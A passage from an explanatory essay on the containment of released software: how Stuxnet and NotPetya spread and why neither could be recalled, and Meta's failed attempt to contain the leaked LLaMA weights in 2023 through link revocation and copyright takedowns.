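Liam O'Murchu of Symantec instead concluded from the logs that every infection had begun outside Natanz, according to Virus Bulletin's *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets* (2014). The build that spread most widely was already moving between Iranian companies in April 2010. Goodin reports on the technology site Ars Technica that Kim Zetter's 2014 book *Countdown to Zero Day* also describes the worm starting at a few chosen targets and reaching the enrichment plant later.

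Connecting an infected laptop to the Internet would not have been enough to send Stuxnet abroad, because its network methods worked only within a local network. The software engineer Larry Constantine makes this objection in Schneier on Security's *Another Stuxnet Post*, but he goes too far when he adds that Stuxnet was never widespread. People carried it from one local network to another on USB sticks and in project files, and Symantec found 1,800 domain names among the traced infections.

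The logs do not rule out that someone carried a copy out of Natanz. If a contractor took the worm into the plant and an engineer later took it out, the log would still begin at the contractor. But the worldwide spread can be explained without such an exit, because most of it can be traced in the logs through Behpajooh and its customers. Sanger told Michigan Public in 2012 that he and his colleagues "had it backward" when they first thought officials had released the worm on the Internet in the hope of getting it into Iran's nuclear facilities, but that first idea now looks closer to the truth.

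If Sanger is right, more careful programming would have kept the worm inside the plant. If the logs are more reliable than his account, the makers had to release it on contractors' computers to get it inside, and had little control over whom those contractors worked with next.

### The effect on the centrifuges

Officials also told Sanger that attacks in the weeks after the discovery temporarily disabled nearly 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges then spinning at Natanz, a figure that has been widely quoted. The Obama administration estimated internally that the attacks had delayed Iran's programme by 18 months to two years. Other experts, some in government, were more sceptical because Iran's enrichment had steadily recovered.

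Sanger's timing is doubtful. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that studies inspectors' reports on Natanz, estimated in December 2010 that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. The number matches Sanger's, but the replacement came several months before the attacks he describes. He also says that a new version brought down just under 1,000 centrifuges within a week of Obama's decision to continue, whereas the payload that Symantec analysed needed almost 13 days on a newly infected controller before its first attack. Nobody has recovered a version built after April 2010, but one may have existed, because in July 2010 the security company ESET found a Stuxnet driver that was signed with a second stolen certificate and belonged to none of the known builds.

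It is also hard to say how many centrifuges the worm broke. The design was old and unreliable, and the CIA had been slipping faulty parts into Iran's supply for years. According to Sanger, when a few machines failed, the Iranians shut down whole groups of 164 and removed centrifuges that had seemed to work well. Six such groups make 984 machines, so "nearly 1,000" could partly be a count of machines the operators removed. Those removals would also have served the attackers' aims, but they depended on the operators' decisions and were harder to predict from the code.

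In their analysis of Stuxnet 0.5, McDonald and colleagues compare Natanz's uranium output with the dates of Stuxnet's development. They point to dips in production but conclude that nobody knows whether the valve attack worked.

### Why nobody recalled it

Stuxnet's makers had much of what they needed to recall it. An infected computer with internet access sent its name, its network addresses and whether it had Siemens software to one of two servers, which had web addresses similar to those of football sites. The server could reply with a program, which the infected computer would run. Copies on the same local network also compared version numbers, and the older copy fetched the newer version. The code included an uninstall routine that deleted Stuxnet's main files. In principle, the makers could have released a new version that did nothing except remove itself and the copies it replaced.

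Symantec saw no sign that Stuxnet's makers sent any program through its command-and-control servers. An uninstaller sent that way would have reached only some copies. Copies could update each other only within a local network, so on an isolated network somebody would have had to carry the uninstaller in on a USB stick or in a project file, as somebody had carried in the worm. Copies of version 0.5 were programmed to stop contacting the servers after 11 January 2009 but could go on infecting new computers until that July.

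The attackers soon lost the use of the servers for the 1.x versions as well. VirusBlokAda, a security company in Belarus, reported the worm on 17 June 2010, and Symantec was monitoring traffic to the servers by 20 July. Iran appears to have blocked connections to them in August. By February 2011 somebody had redirected both server addresses to stop the attackers from using them.

In theory, whoever controlled those addresses could have sent the uninstaller instead. Symantec describes replies scrambled with a fixed key that analysts had already extracted, and mentions no signature verifying the sender. Symantec used the traffic to help warn the owners of infected computers and left the removal to them. Running an uninstaller on strangers' computers would have meant using those machines without permission, the kind of conduct for which a jury had convicted Morris.

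The makers also had reasons not to try recalling the worm. Analysts would have captured any removal program and seen that somebody was still managing the operation. An uninstaller that spread among the contractors might have followed the worm into Natanz and removed the copies that were working as intended. According to Sanger, Obama asked his advisers, "Should we shut this thing down?" They told him it was unclear how much the Iranians knew and showed him evidence that the worm was still causing havoc. He decided to continue. Sanger describes no proposal to withdraw only the copies that had got out.

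### What limited the harm

The equipment check did most to limit physical damage. Of the roughly 100,000 hosts in Symantec's count, very few can have had a controller attached to at least 33 of the right converters. On the other hosts, Stuxnet was an unwanted program that the owners had to remove.

The limits on spreading were less effective. Stuxnet deleted itself from a USB stick once the stick had infected three computers, but those computers could infect new sticks. The worm could therefore keep growing through USB sticks alone as long as every three infected computers passed it to more than one new stick between them. The limit did not apply to infections across a local network. Another setting stopped a computer from infecting sticks 21 days after it had caught the worm. This probably helped more, but by then the worm might have reached other computers on the same network.

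Stuxnet's stop date was a simple kill switch. The worm would not install itself on a computer whose clock was past 24 June 2012. This required no action from owners and worked even on machines that no server could reach. However, the date fell two years after Stuxnet was discovered, so it did not slow the spread in 2010, and Symantec describes it as blocking new infections, not removing old ones. Version 0.5 had an earlier stop date, 12 days after the first 1.x build, which suggests that the makers used it to retire the old version on schedule.

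Stuxnet did not install itself on a computer if it found its infection marker, the number 19790509, in the Windows settings. Morris had weakened the marker in his own worm because he feared people would fake it, but Stuxnet's makers left theirs intact and relied on nobody finding it. Once Symantec had published the number, any administrator could add it to block the worm.

Microsoft patched the shortcut flaw on 2 August 2010 and the printer flaw on 14 September, after most of the spread that Symantec measured. It had patched the other network flaw in October 2008, but Stuxnet still exploited it on computers without the patch. None of these patches removed existing copies of Stuxnet or closed the project-file route, which exploited a weakness in Siemens's software that was not added to the public catalogue of flaws until 2012.

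### What a stop date could not undo

After June 2012, antivirus companies still held thousands of copies of Stuxnet, and a skilled reader could learn from any of them how to attack a controller while its operators saw normal readings. The stop date was only a value in the configuration data. Symantec published its exact position, and someone with a copy could change it.

Symantec withheld one file name from its account of the project-file attack to avoid helping imitators, much as the MIT and Berkeley teams had kept their reconstruction of the Morris worm private. It expected few imitators because building such a program had taken a lot of money and expertise. The payload would also have been useless against a plant with different equipment, so anyone reusing it would have had to redo the hardest part of the work.

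Stuxnet's general method was easier to copy than its code. An analysis quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on Stuxnet* describes the worm as a "useful blueprint" because it showed that attackers could get into a well-defended site through contractors with weaker security. Keeping the code secret would not have hidden that lesson for long. Control Global's *Unlearned lessons from Stuxnet* (2025), an opinion piece about a congressional hearing held 15 years after the discovery, argues that critical infrastructure is still open to attacks of this type, but it does not show that anyone has reused Stuxnet's code.

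Reuse is hard to trace because Stuxnet's makers also borrowed from others. Another malicious program had exploited the shortcut flaw in November 2008, and a security magazine had published the printer flaw in April 2009. An attacker who later used either flaw might have learned of it from Stuxnet or from the same sources its makers used.

Microsoft's patch of August 2010 did not fully fix the shortcut flaw. In March 2015 the Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of flaws from researchers, disclosed that Michael Heerklotz had found a way around it, and Microsoft issued another patch. For more than four years, computers with the first patch had still been open to attack through shortcut files, although an attacker would have had to build the files differently from Stuxnet's.

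## NotPetya, 2017

Unlike Stuxnet, which attacked only controllers that had the right equipment attached, NotPetya tried to destroy the data on nearly every Windows computer it reached. Its makers released it on 27 June 2017, the eve of Ukraine's Constitution Day, through the update system of M.E.Doc, a program that Ukrainian businesses used to file their taxes. Infected computers displayed a demand for $300 in bitcoin, which made the attack look like ordinary ransomware, in which criminals encrypt a victim's files and sell back the key, but NotPetya's makers had no working key to sell.

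### The update server

About 80 per cent of Ukrainian businesses used the program M.E.Doc, according to *The MeDoc Connection* (2017) by Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco. Cisco sent two specialists to Ukraine within days of the attack to help Intellect Service, the program's maker. Intellect Service gave them its logs and code, so the record of how the attack began is unusually good.

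The attackers had been able to alter the program for months. The antivirus company ESET examined every M.E.Doc update from 2017 and found a backdoor in at least three of them, released on 14 April, 15 May and 22 June. ESET's *Analysis of TeleBots' cunning backdoor* (2017) explains that the backdoor used the program's regular check for updates. Each check sent the official registration numbers of the organisations whose accounts were on the computer, and the reply could contain commands to run or a program to install. All this traffic went to M.E.Doc's own server, so network managers would not have seen an unfamiliar address.

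The attackers had probably used this route once before. On 18 May, ransomware called XData began to spread, mostly in Ukraine, from computers that had just run M.E.Doc. It infected few companies. ESET suggests this was because Intellect Service had sent out an update without the backdoor on 17 May, and most customers had already installed it. If so, the company removed malicious code from most of its customers' computers without knowing it was there, which is close to an accidental recall. Victims of XData could also recover their files, because somebody posted the master keys on a public forum and ESET used them to build a decryption tool.

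The table gives a timeline of the June attack. It combines the logs that Talos recovered with a time from Microsoft and one from the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Yuriy Sergeyevich Andrienko* (2020), an indictment of six Russian intelligence officers. Ukrainian time was three hours ahead of the times shown.

| Time on 27 June (UTC) | Event | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8:57 a.m. | Somebody logs in to the update server with an administrator's stolen password | Cisco Talos |
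| 8:59 a.m. | After one failed attempt, the intruder gains full control of the server | Cisco Talos |
| 9:11 a.m. | The server starts forwarding update requests to a rented machine in France | Cisco Talos |
| About 10:30 a.m. | M.E.Doc's updater starts NotPetya on customers' computers | Microsoft |
| 11:23 a.m. | NotPetya infects the first computer at a Pennsylvania hospital group | US Department of Justice |
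| 12:31 p.m. | The last forwarded request fails | Cisco Talos |
| 12:33 p.m. | The intruder restores the server's original settings | Cisco Talos |
| 7:46 p.m. | Somebody wipes the machine in France | Cisco Talos |

The whole delivery took about three hours and 20 minutes. Customers had only to leave M.E.Doc running, since it checked for updates by itself.

### Why patched machines fell

NotPetya then looked for other computers on the same network. According to Microsoft, an infected workstation tried the roughly 250 addresses in its own block of the network. On a domain controller, a server that manages which users can access which systems, NotPetya requested a list of every block and the computers in it from the service that assigns network addresses. A single infected domain controller could therefore reveal computers throughout the company.

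Windows keeps the credentials of logged-in users in memory, and NotPetya carried a program that read them. NotPetya used these credentials to copy itself to another computer and start the copy there with PsExec or Windows Management Instrumentation, two tools that administrators use to manage computers remotely.

This method used a valid login from an account with the right to install software on the receiving machine. It needed no flaw in that machine, so a patch could not stop it. Administrators often use one account on many computers, so a single stolen login could give NotPetya access to hundreds of fully patched machines. The Dutch security company Fox-IT warned in its *Live Incident Blog* (2017), written during the outbreak, that patching alone would not stop the spread.

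According to the US Department of Justice, NotPetya tried stolen credentials first and used exploits only if those failed. That order suggests that stolen credentials caused many of the infections, but the code does not show how many machines each method infected. The indictment describes only one company's infection in detail, that of the hospital group Heritage Valley, where the worm spread from the first computer using stolen credentials.

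NotPetya's credential reader was descended from Mimikatz, a program whose author had lost control of it. According to the Columbia University case study *NotPetya* (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021), the French programmer Benjamin Delpy wrote Mimikatz in 2011 to prove to Microsoft that an intruder could read Windows passwords from memory. After Russian agents forced him to hand over the code, he published it so that defenders could study what the agents already had. Attackers then adopted it as a standard tool. Cisco Talos (2017) found that NotPetya's version resembled Mimikatz but was not the same program.

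### EternalBlue and the March patch

NotPetya's best-known exploit, EternalBlue, attacked a flaw in an old version of the Windows file-sharing system. Steinberg and colleagues attribute the exploit to the US National Security Agency (NSA), which kept the flaw secret for five years. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit online. Nobody could recall it after that, because the agency had no list of the people who had downloaded it and no way to reach their copies.

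Microsoft could still make the copies less useful by patching Windows. Reportedly warned of the leak, it released a patch on 14 March, a month before the exploits were published and 105 days before NotPetya. The patch blocked EternalBlue on every computer that had it installed. It also blocked EternalRomance, a related exploit from the same group, which NotPetya used against older versions of Windows.

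Steinberg and colleagues report, however, that millions of systems still lacked the patch after WannaCry, a worm that spread in May using the same exploit. Microsoft released patches for some older versions of Windows only after the leak, and none for the oldest. Maersk, the Danish shipping company, had run some of its servers on Windows 2000, which Microsoft no longer supported. Owners who could not patch in time could turn off the old file-sharing system. Microsoft also suggested blocking the network ports that NotPetya used, but warned that this might badly disrupt a company's work.

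NotPetya's makers also modified DoublePulsar, a program that EternalBlue installed to let an attacker run code on the machine. Defenders had tools that scanned networks for DoublePulsar, and Cisco Talos found that NotPetya's makers had changed only a few bytes to hide their version from these tools.

### Encryption without a key

NotPetya destroyed data in two stages. It spread, then encrypted files with dozens of common extensions and scheduled a restart. Microsoft found that the restart came at a random time 10 to 60 minutes after infection, while Cisco Talos put it at an hour.

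The encrypted files might in theory have been recoverable. NotPetya generated a key for each drive, encrypted it with the makers' public key and put the result in the ransom note, so whoever held the matching private key might have been able to decrypt it. ESET found mistakes that made recovery harder. NotPetya encrypted only the first megabyte of each file and did not change file names, so victims could not easily tell which files it had damaged. For files larger than a megabyte, there was no way to check whether a key was correct.

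On computers where NotPetya had gained administrator privileges, it replaced the code that starts the computer. After the restart, the new code encrypted the disk while showing a message that claimed the computer was checking the disk for errors. NotPetya's makers took this code from Petya, earlier criminal ransomware whose victims could pay to recover their disks, and altered it so that recovery was impossible. ESET's *TeleBots are back* (2017) reports that the makers could not have supplied a key, and that victims could not have entered one anyway because it contained characters the ransom screen did not accept.

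NotPetya wiped the first ten sectors of the disk if it failed to replace the start-up code or found Kaspersky's antivirus program running. Posteo, the email provider that hosted the makers' mailbox, soon closed it, so victims could no longer write to them. In *NotPetya (2017)*, an entry in an online guide to international cyber law, Minárik reports that only about $10,000 in ransom had been collected by 4 July and thinks the ransom demand was most likely a cover.

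### Copies that died and data that stayed lost

Nobody could have recalled NotPetya, but its running copies did not last long. Each copy wrecked its host within about an hour, after which the host could not infect others. The Morris worm kept reinfecting machines but left their files unharmed.

Until 12:33 p.m., NotPetya's makers could have sent another program to any infected computer running M.E.Doc, because those computers checked in for commands. They could not reach computers that caught NotPetya from others on the network, because the worm did not contact a control server. At 10 a.m. they could still have stopped infecting new companies by restoring the update server's settings, but the copies already moving through company networks would have kept spreading.

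The attackers seem to have closed their own channels on purpose. Somebody restored the settings, wiped the French server and, on the same day, redirected the web address that controlled another of the group's backdoors to a private network address, which leads nowhere on the Internet. ESET reports the redirection without explaining it, but the attackers were most likely hiding their tracks.

Microsoft and antivirus companies sent out updates that recognised NotPetya, and owners installed the March patch. These measures protected computers that the worm had not reached, but they came too late for any that had already restarted. Removing the worm did not recover the data on an encrypted disk, so owners had to reinstall Windows and restore whatever they had backed up.

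The backdoor remained on computers that had installed the June update but escaped the attack. Pindrop, a security company, reported that Intellect Service had prepared a new update with added protection but could not send it because Ukrainian police had confiscated its update servers. The seizure cut the attackers off from the backdoor, which depended on those servers, but it also kept Intellect Service from replacing the backdoored files on every customer's computer at once, which no other company could do.

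### Maersk's last domain controller

Maersk ran 76 ports and nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity. According to Steinberg and colleagues, NotPetya got in through a single computer in Odessa, where the company had installed M.E.Doc to file its Ukrainian taxes. The worm spread from there through a worldwide network with few internal barriers. Seventeen ports stopped working, and the company lost its booking system.

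Staff took about two hours to disconnect the whole network. Infected computers restarted within an hour, so many were lost before staff finished.

The recovery team in Britain, which had up to 600 people working at a time, found backups of most individual servers. The backups were three to seven days old, according to a WIRED passage reproduced in *Sobering Account of the NotPetya Cyberattack* (2018). The team could not find a backup of the domain controllers. Without one, it had the data but no record of which users and machines were allowed to use it.

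Maersk had about 150 domain controllers, and each constantly copied its data to the others. If one broke, any of the rest could replace it. This works well when machines fail one at a time and for unrelated reasons, but all of Maersk's were on one network and ran Windows. The worm could reach them all in the same afternoon, so the copies offered less protection than their number suggested.

After calling hundreds of IT staff in offices around the world, Maersk's team found one intact domain controller, in Ghana. A power cut had disconnected that office before the worm reached the machine. The connection from Ghana was too slow to send the data, so an employee carried it to Nigeria and gave it to a colleague, who flew it to Britain. Maersk then rebuilt a network of 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days, though full recovery took nearly two months.

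Maersk's IT managers had warned about old software and weak barriers inside the network. The company had planned and budgeted for a redesign but never carried it out, because finishing it did not count towards the bonuses of the executives in charge. Steinberg and colleagues argue that separate networks would have contained much of the damage. That is likely, given how the worm moved, but the barriers would have had to restrict administrators' accounts as well as connections.

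Most of these details come from one article, WIRED's *The Untold Story Of NotPetya, The Most Devastating Cyberattack In History* (2018). Steinberg and colleagues cite it heavily, which is partly why the two accounts agree.

### What limited the harm

NotPetya's makers limited it to attacking computers on the networks it was already in, whereas WannaCry had scanned the whole Internet for victims. This was probably the limit that mattered most. Talos concluded that every initial infection came through M.E.Doc. ESET found that companies abroad were infected through their private connections to branches or business partners in Ukraine. The worm reached Heritage Valley through the network of another organisation, which the indictment does not name.

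The makers also concentrated the damage in Ukraine by using M.E.Doc. Police there confirmed more than 2,000 affected companies. PortSwigger's *Russia accused of being responsible for one of 2017's biggest cybersecurity incidents* (2018) reports ESET's estimate that 80 per cent of all infections were in Ukraine. Microsoft counted 12,500 machines in the country that had encountered NotPetya, and saw infections in 64 other countries.

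These figures are hard to reconcile. Maersk alone rebuilt 45,000 personal computers. If NotPetya had wiped most of them, and they were among the 20 per cent of infections outside Ukraine, around 180,000 computers must have been infected inside the country, about 14 times Microsoft's count. Security companies see only the computers that run their products and report back, and a wiped computer may never report. ESET's 80 per cent is therefore better read as Ukraine's share of the infections ESET detected.

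The short delay before the restart also limited the spread. With a week instead of an hour, a copy could have followed far more connections, but defenders would have had a week to find it, so the makers may have kept the delay short to make sure of the damage. Closing the update server after three hours and 20 minutes had a clearer effect, since Cisco Talos saw no new organisations infected after that.

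On the day of the attack Amit Serper, a researcher at the security company Cybereason, noticed that NotPetya checked the Windows folder for a file called "perfc", a version of its own name, and quit if the file was there. The makers had evidently meant it as an infection marker. An administrator could therefore block the encryption on an uninfected computer by creating an empty file with that name. News reports called this a vaccine and not a kill switch, because it protected only the machines on which somebody had created the file. Like the "sh" directory that Purdue had suggested in 1988, it would fail if the next version used a different name. It also came too late for most victims, since the makers had stopped infecting new companies by early afternoon.

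Talos tested a tool that prevents any program from changing a disk's start-up code, and the code stayed intact. Some precautions required no knowledge of NotPetya. Microsoft's *Update on Petya malware attacks* (2017) recommended dividing networks into segments and giving accounts only the powers they need, and Talos advised keeping backups offline. A company that had taken these precautions before 27 June could limit the damage to one office and restore it from backups. Taking them on the day helped only where the worm had not yet arrived.

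Maersk's recovery depended on luck. A power cut happened to disconnect its office in Ghana, which protected the data there as an offline backup would have. Other companies may have had similar luck that nobody wrote about, and companies without it are less likely to have told a magazine how they recovered.

### The attributions and the question of intent

Ukraine's security service blamed Russia within days. According to DW (2018), it linked NotPetya to the hackers who had attacked the country's power grid in December 2016, and said the main purpose was to destroy data and spread panic. ESET had reached a similar view from the code, in which the list of file types to encrypt closely resembled the one in KillDisk, a wiper used against Ukrainian targets in 2016 by a group ESET calls TeleBots.

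The British government accused the Russian military of the NotPetya attack in February 2018. According to the Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks*, the National Cyber Security Centre assessed that the Russian military was "almost certainly" responsible, and ministers then judged from that assessment and "the broader context" that the Kremlin was responsible. The White House made the same accusation and called NotPetya the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history. Later estimates put the damage at about $10 billion. Russia denied responsibility and pointed out that the attack had also hit Russian companies.

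In October 2020 a grand jury in Pittsburgh indicted six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The indictment accuses four of them, Yuriy Andrienko, Sergey Detistov, Pavel Frolov and Petr Pliskin, of developing parts of NotPetya. All six belonged to Unit 74455, which the indictment says is the group ESET calls TeleBots. It gives more detail than the 2018 statements, including the officers' research into Ukrainian company numbers from April 2017, but it does not include the evidence for these claims. The US Department of Justice noted in its announcement, *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive Malware* (2020), that the charges were only accusations.

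It is less clear whether the officers wanted the worm to spread around the world. The indictment says that NotPetya was "designed to spread to connected networks belonging to other victims" and that the conspirators celebrated afterwards. The code fits that description, because it did not try to distinguish one company's network from another's. But the celebration on the day of the attack does not show that they wanted it to spread worldwide, since the damage to Ukraine's banks and ministries was enough reason to celebrate.

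ESET thought that the makers "underestimated" how far NotPetya would spread. Its evidence shows that they controlled the update server, but it does not show what they expected. The May attack makes the idea more plausible. XData had infected few companies, perhaps only because of the update of 17 May, and the makers may have concluded that the method was weak. For June they added two exploits and another way to use stolen credentials. The damage to Rosneft and Gazprom, two of Russia's largest state-owned companies, also looks more like an accident than a plan.

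On the other hand, foreign companies with Ukrainian branches had M.E.Doc on their computers, and the makers could see through the backdoor exactly which organisations they had reached. They could have left some out, but the indictment mentions no attempt to do so. They could also have added a check for location or language, as Stuxnet's makers had checked for equipment. Talos thinks the targets included any organisation that chose to do business with Ukraine, and Steinberg and colleagues describe the attack as a warning to such companies. Both infer the motive from the choice of software, which almost any business in Ukraine would have had to use for its taxes.

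The evidence best supports the view that the makers aimed at Ukraine and did little to protect anyone connected to it. The British government called the attack "reckless", which fits that evidence better than a claim that they meant to stop Maersk's ports. The word also fits their open use of the backdoor, which lost them access to most of Ukraine's businesses. Talos thought, with moderate confidence, that they would not have given up that access unless they had, or could easily get, another way into the networks that mattered most to them.

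## The leak of Meta's LLaMA weights, 2023

Unlike NotPetya's makers, who showed no interest in getting their program back, Meta tried to contain LLaMA, its family of language models, after somebody made the weights public in March 2023. Meta knew whom it had sent the files to, controlled the server they came from, and could use a legal procedure to remove copies from American websites. It closed one link within two hours and got GitHub, a site for sharing code, to take down hundreds of repositories, but the weights stayed available throughout.

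### A release to approved researchers

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (24 February 2023) announced models in four sizes, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, or weights. Meta had trained them on more text than developers typically used, with one trillion tokens (pieces of words) for the smallest and 1.4 trillion for the two largest.

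This kind of training costs the developer more but produces a small model that is cheap to run. The research paper *LLaMA* (2023) reports that the 13-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3, an OpenAI model more than ten times its size, on most benchmarks. It could also run on a single graphics processor, the type of chip that does most AI computing. Meta wanted people without large computers to be able to study such models. According to Fortune (2023), Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote that the company was "committed to this open model of research". The low running cost also helped everyone who got the files later.

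Meta called this a public release but decided on access case by case. Academics, industry laboratories and people working in government or civil society could apply through an online form, and the licence allowed only non-commercial use. Meta said it chose these terms partly to prevent misuse. A copy of Meta's instructions, *LLaMA*, shows that successful applicants then got an email with a signed link, which is a web address containing a code. The server checked the code before sending the files, but it did not check who was using the link.

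It is unclear how carefully Meta vetted applicants. The Decoder reported that Reddit users said Meta gave access without much questioning. Two senators later asked the company how many researchers it had approved, which suggests that the number was not public.

### How the torrent worked

On 3 March, a week after the announcement, somebody posted a torrent of the weights on 4chan, a mostly anonymous message board. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* gives this date and reports that the files spread from there through various AI communities.

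A torrent lets people download files from one another's computers, whereas an ordinary download comes from one server, and whoever runs that server can end it by deleting the file. The first person to share the files runs a program that cuts them into small pieces and calculates a fingerprint for each piece, a short code that changes if the piece changes. Other people's programs use the torrent link to find computers that hold some of the pieces, fetch different pieces from different computers, and check each one against its fingerprint. While they download, they also send the pieces they already have to others. Once a second person has a complete set, the first can disconnect and others can still download the files.

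Torrent programs need a way to find each other. The LLaMA link named a tracker, a server that lists the addresses of the people taking part but holds none of the files. If a tracker shuts down, most torrent programs can use a directory that the participants' own computers maintain. The link is a line of text that anyone can paste elsewhere, so deleting the 4chan post would not have stopped people who had already copied the link. A torrent stops working when nobody with a complete set of the files is online, and works again when someone with a complete set returns.

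Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts on GitHub as shawwn (2023), started downloading the torrent that weekend. The download was going to take more than 16 hours, so he looked through the files that had already arrived. One of them contained the link that Meta had emailed to the leaker, and it still worked. Within about half an hour he was running his own experiments with the model, and he put a script on GitHub that let anyone else download it from Meta's server the same way.

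Meta shut off the link within two hours, at around 2 a.m. It was the only source of copies that Meta could close by itself. But Presser already had the files, and about 90 minutes later he had copied them to storage at Cloudflare, an Internet services company, and changed his script to fetch them from there. This Cloudflare service did not charge for downloads, whereas hosting companies normally charge for every gigabyte, which makes very large files expensive to give away.

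Presser's download also showed that the leak was genuine. When he loaded the files from Meta's server into a torrent program, it began sharing them at once, which meant they matched the fingerprints in the torrent. Presser's repository lists their size as about 235 gigabytes, or two bytes for each of the roughly 118 billion weights in the four models. The machine learning engineer Matthew Di Ferrante told The Verge that he had compared the leaked version with an official copy and found they were the same.

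Presser thought Meta could find the leaker by matching the link in the torrent against its list of approved people. Meta would not answer The Verge's questions about where the leak came from. Finding the leaker would have helped Meta decide whom to trust next time, but would not have helped it find the other copies.

### The takedown notices

People soon put LLaMA on GitHub and on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Meta's first known takedown requests came within days. One of these was probably posted on Hugging Face, although Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* describes it as a notice from GitHub. Almost the same words appear in a Hugging Face post by a staff member, osanseviero, in *Legal issue(s)*, and Clement Delangue, who publicised the notice, was Hugging Face's chief executive. The staff member asked both Meta and the uploader to explain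 themselves, in public if possible. Delangue warned users against uploading the weights, and Vice found the repository offline.

On 20 March OpSec Online, a company acting for Meta, sent GitHub a copyright notice. US law protects a website from liability for what its users upload if the site removes material when a copyright owner complains. The notice, which GitHub published (Meta, 2023), listed only the address of Presser's repository. OpSec added that it had looked at a "representative number" of forks, the copies that other users make of a repository, and believed that all or most of them infringed to the same extent. Because there were more than 100 forks, GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories, including Presser's.

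GitHub took down 403 repositories, but these held only directions for getting the weights. Presser's contained a script and a page of instructions. The weights were hosted at Cloudflare, and the notice listed no address there.

Presser contested the notice, arguing that copyright did not cover the material. Under GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, the site restores contested content after 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner goes to court first. GitHub restored the repository, and Meta seems to have taken no further legal action, according to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, which summarises a Business Insider report.

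Meta may have had a good reason not to sue. A computer calculates weights during training and nobody writes them by hand, so a court might have ruled that no one can own copyright in them, which would have weakened Meta's control of every model it released afterwards. Meta also could not rely on the licence against people who downloaded the files from a torrent, because only the approved researchers had agreed to it.

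### What the notices could and could not reach

A copyright takedown notice works on a company that stores the material, has a legal address and wants to keep its protection from lawsuits. Such notices therefore worked for a time on GitHub and Hugging Face, but they could not delete the weights from the computers of people in the torrent. A copyright owner can join a torrent, record the other participants' IP addresses and pursue them through their Internet providers, as music companies have tried to do, but only one at a time. The approved researchers were also entitled to keep their copies.

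Removal was patchy even on the sites that obeyed takedown notices. In November 2024, 20 months after the leak, Hugging Face still had a page, Neko-Institute-of-Science's *LLaMA-7B-HF*, that offered the smallest model in a converted format. The page also included a torrent link for all four sizes, to save Hugging Face the cost of the traffic.

The notices did affect people who had a reputation to protect. Justine Tunney (2023), a developer who worked on a popular program for running LLaMA, told new users in April to request access from Meta. But some people turned to torrents because of the notices. In *Could someone put this file in a torrent, please?*, a discussion on the Hugging Face page for a model derived from LLaMA, edmundronald was told that a torrent existed but that linking to it there would be illegal, and was directed to a chat server where it could be found. The discussion also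 raised the idea that a torrent would be useful if Meta had the page taken down. One short thread is weak evidence of a trend, but it shows that users understood that Meta could not shut down the torrents.

### From LLaMA to Alpaca, Vicuna and laptops

Stella Biderman, director of the AI research group EleutherAI, told The Verge that hardware would be the main constraint, since most people could not run the largest model. She was right about the files as Meta supplied them, but users got round much of the problem by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits and loses a little accuracy. The table shows the memory needed for the weights alone, calculated from the number of parameters.

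| Parameters | 16 bits per weight, as supplied | 8 bits | 4 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion | 14 GB | 7 GB | 3.5 GB |
| 13 billion | 26 GB | 13 GB | 6.5 GB |
| 33 billion | 66 GB | 33 GB | 16.5 GB |
| 65 billion | 130 GB | 65 GB | 32.5 GB |

By 5 March, two days after the leak, someone had reported running the 65-billion model at 8 bits on one rented processor with 80 GB of memory, for $1.50 an hour. *Meta's LLaMA 4-bit chatbot guide for language model hackers and engineer* (cedrickchee, 2023) gave instructions from 9 March for home graphics cards with as little as 6 GB, enough for the smallest model at 4 bits. It also pointed to new torrents of the compressed weights. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, describes the programmer Simon Willison running the 13-billion model on a MacBook laptop.

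LLaMA as released only continued text, so a user who wanted an explanation of relativity had to type "the theory of relativity is" and let the model finish the sentence. On 13 March researchers at Stanford announced Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions. They withheld its weights while they talked to Meta, and soon took down their public demonstration because of its false answers and rising cost. Alpaca would probably have existed without the leak, since Meta intended LLaMA for applicants such as university teams.

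Vicuna, a chatbot that a group from several universities fine-tuned from LLaMA, followed at the end of March. The group complied with Meta's licence by publishing only the differences between Vicuna's weights and LLaMA's, so that a user needed the original to rebuild the model. But anyone who had both files could add them together and pass on the result. On 19 April, less than seven weeks after the leak, Willison (2023) wrote about LLaVA, which combined Vicuna with a vision model so that it could discuss pictures.

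Even if Meta had erased every copy of the original files that day, Vicuna and LLaVA would still have run. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights slightly but keeps most of what the original learned, so a search for exact copies would have missed these models as well as the compressed versions. To recall LLaMA, Meta would have had to find each derived model and persuade its maker to give it up.

Meta could not have withdrawn its method either. Its paper described the sources of the training text, and by June a project called RedPajama had reproduced the dataset and trained models on it without using the leaked files.

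### The argument in 2023

Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, told people to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts" and called the release of such models a terrible idea. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution thought Meta had ended up with the worst of both approaches. In CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, he said the model was still relatively closed to ordinary people but open to any malicious person who looked for it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, worried less about this model than about the habit of releasing such models widely. He argued that nobody fully knew what they could do, so each release was another chance for someone to discover a dangerous ability when it was too late to take the model back. Anthropic sold access to models it kept on its own servers, so it stood to gain if other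 companies did the same.

Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023), the chair and senior Republican of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, wrote to Zuckerberg on 6 June. They put "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta should have known the files would get out because it had done so little to protect them. They found no meaningful risk assessment in Meta's publications. They also asked why Meta had not let researchers use the model on the company's servers, which would have kept the weights in one place.

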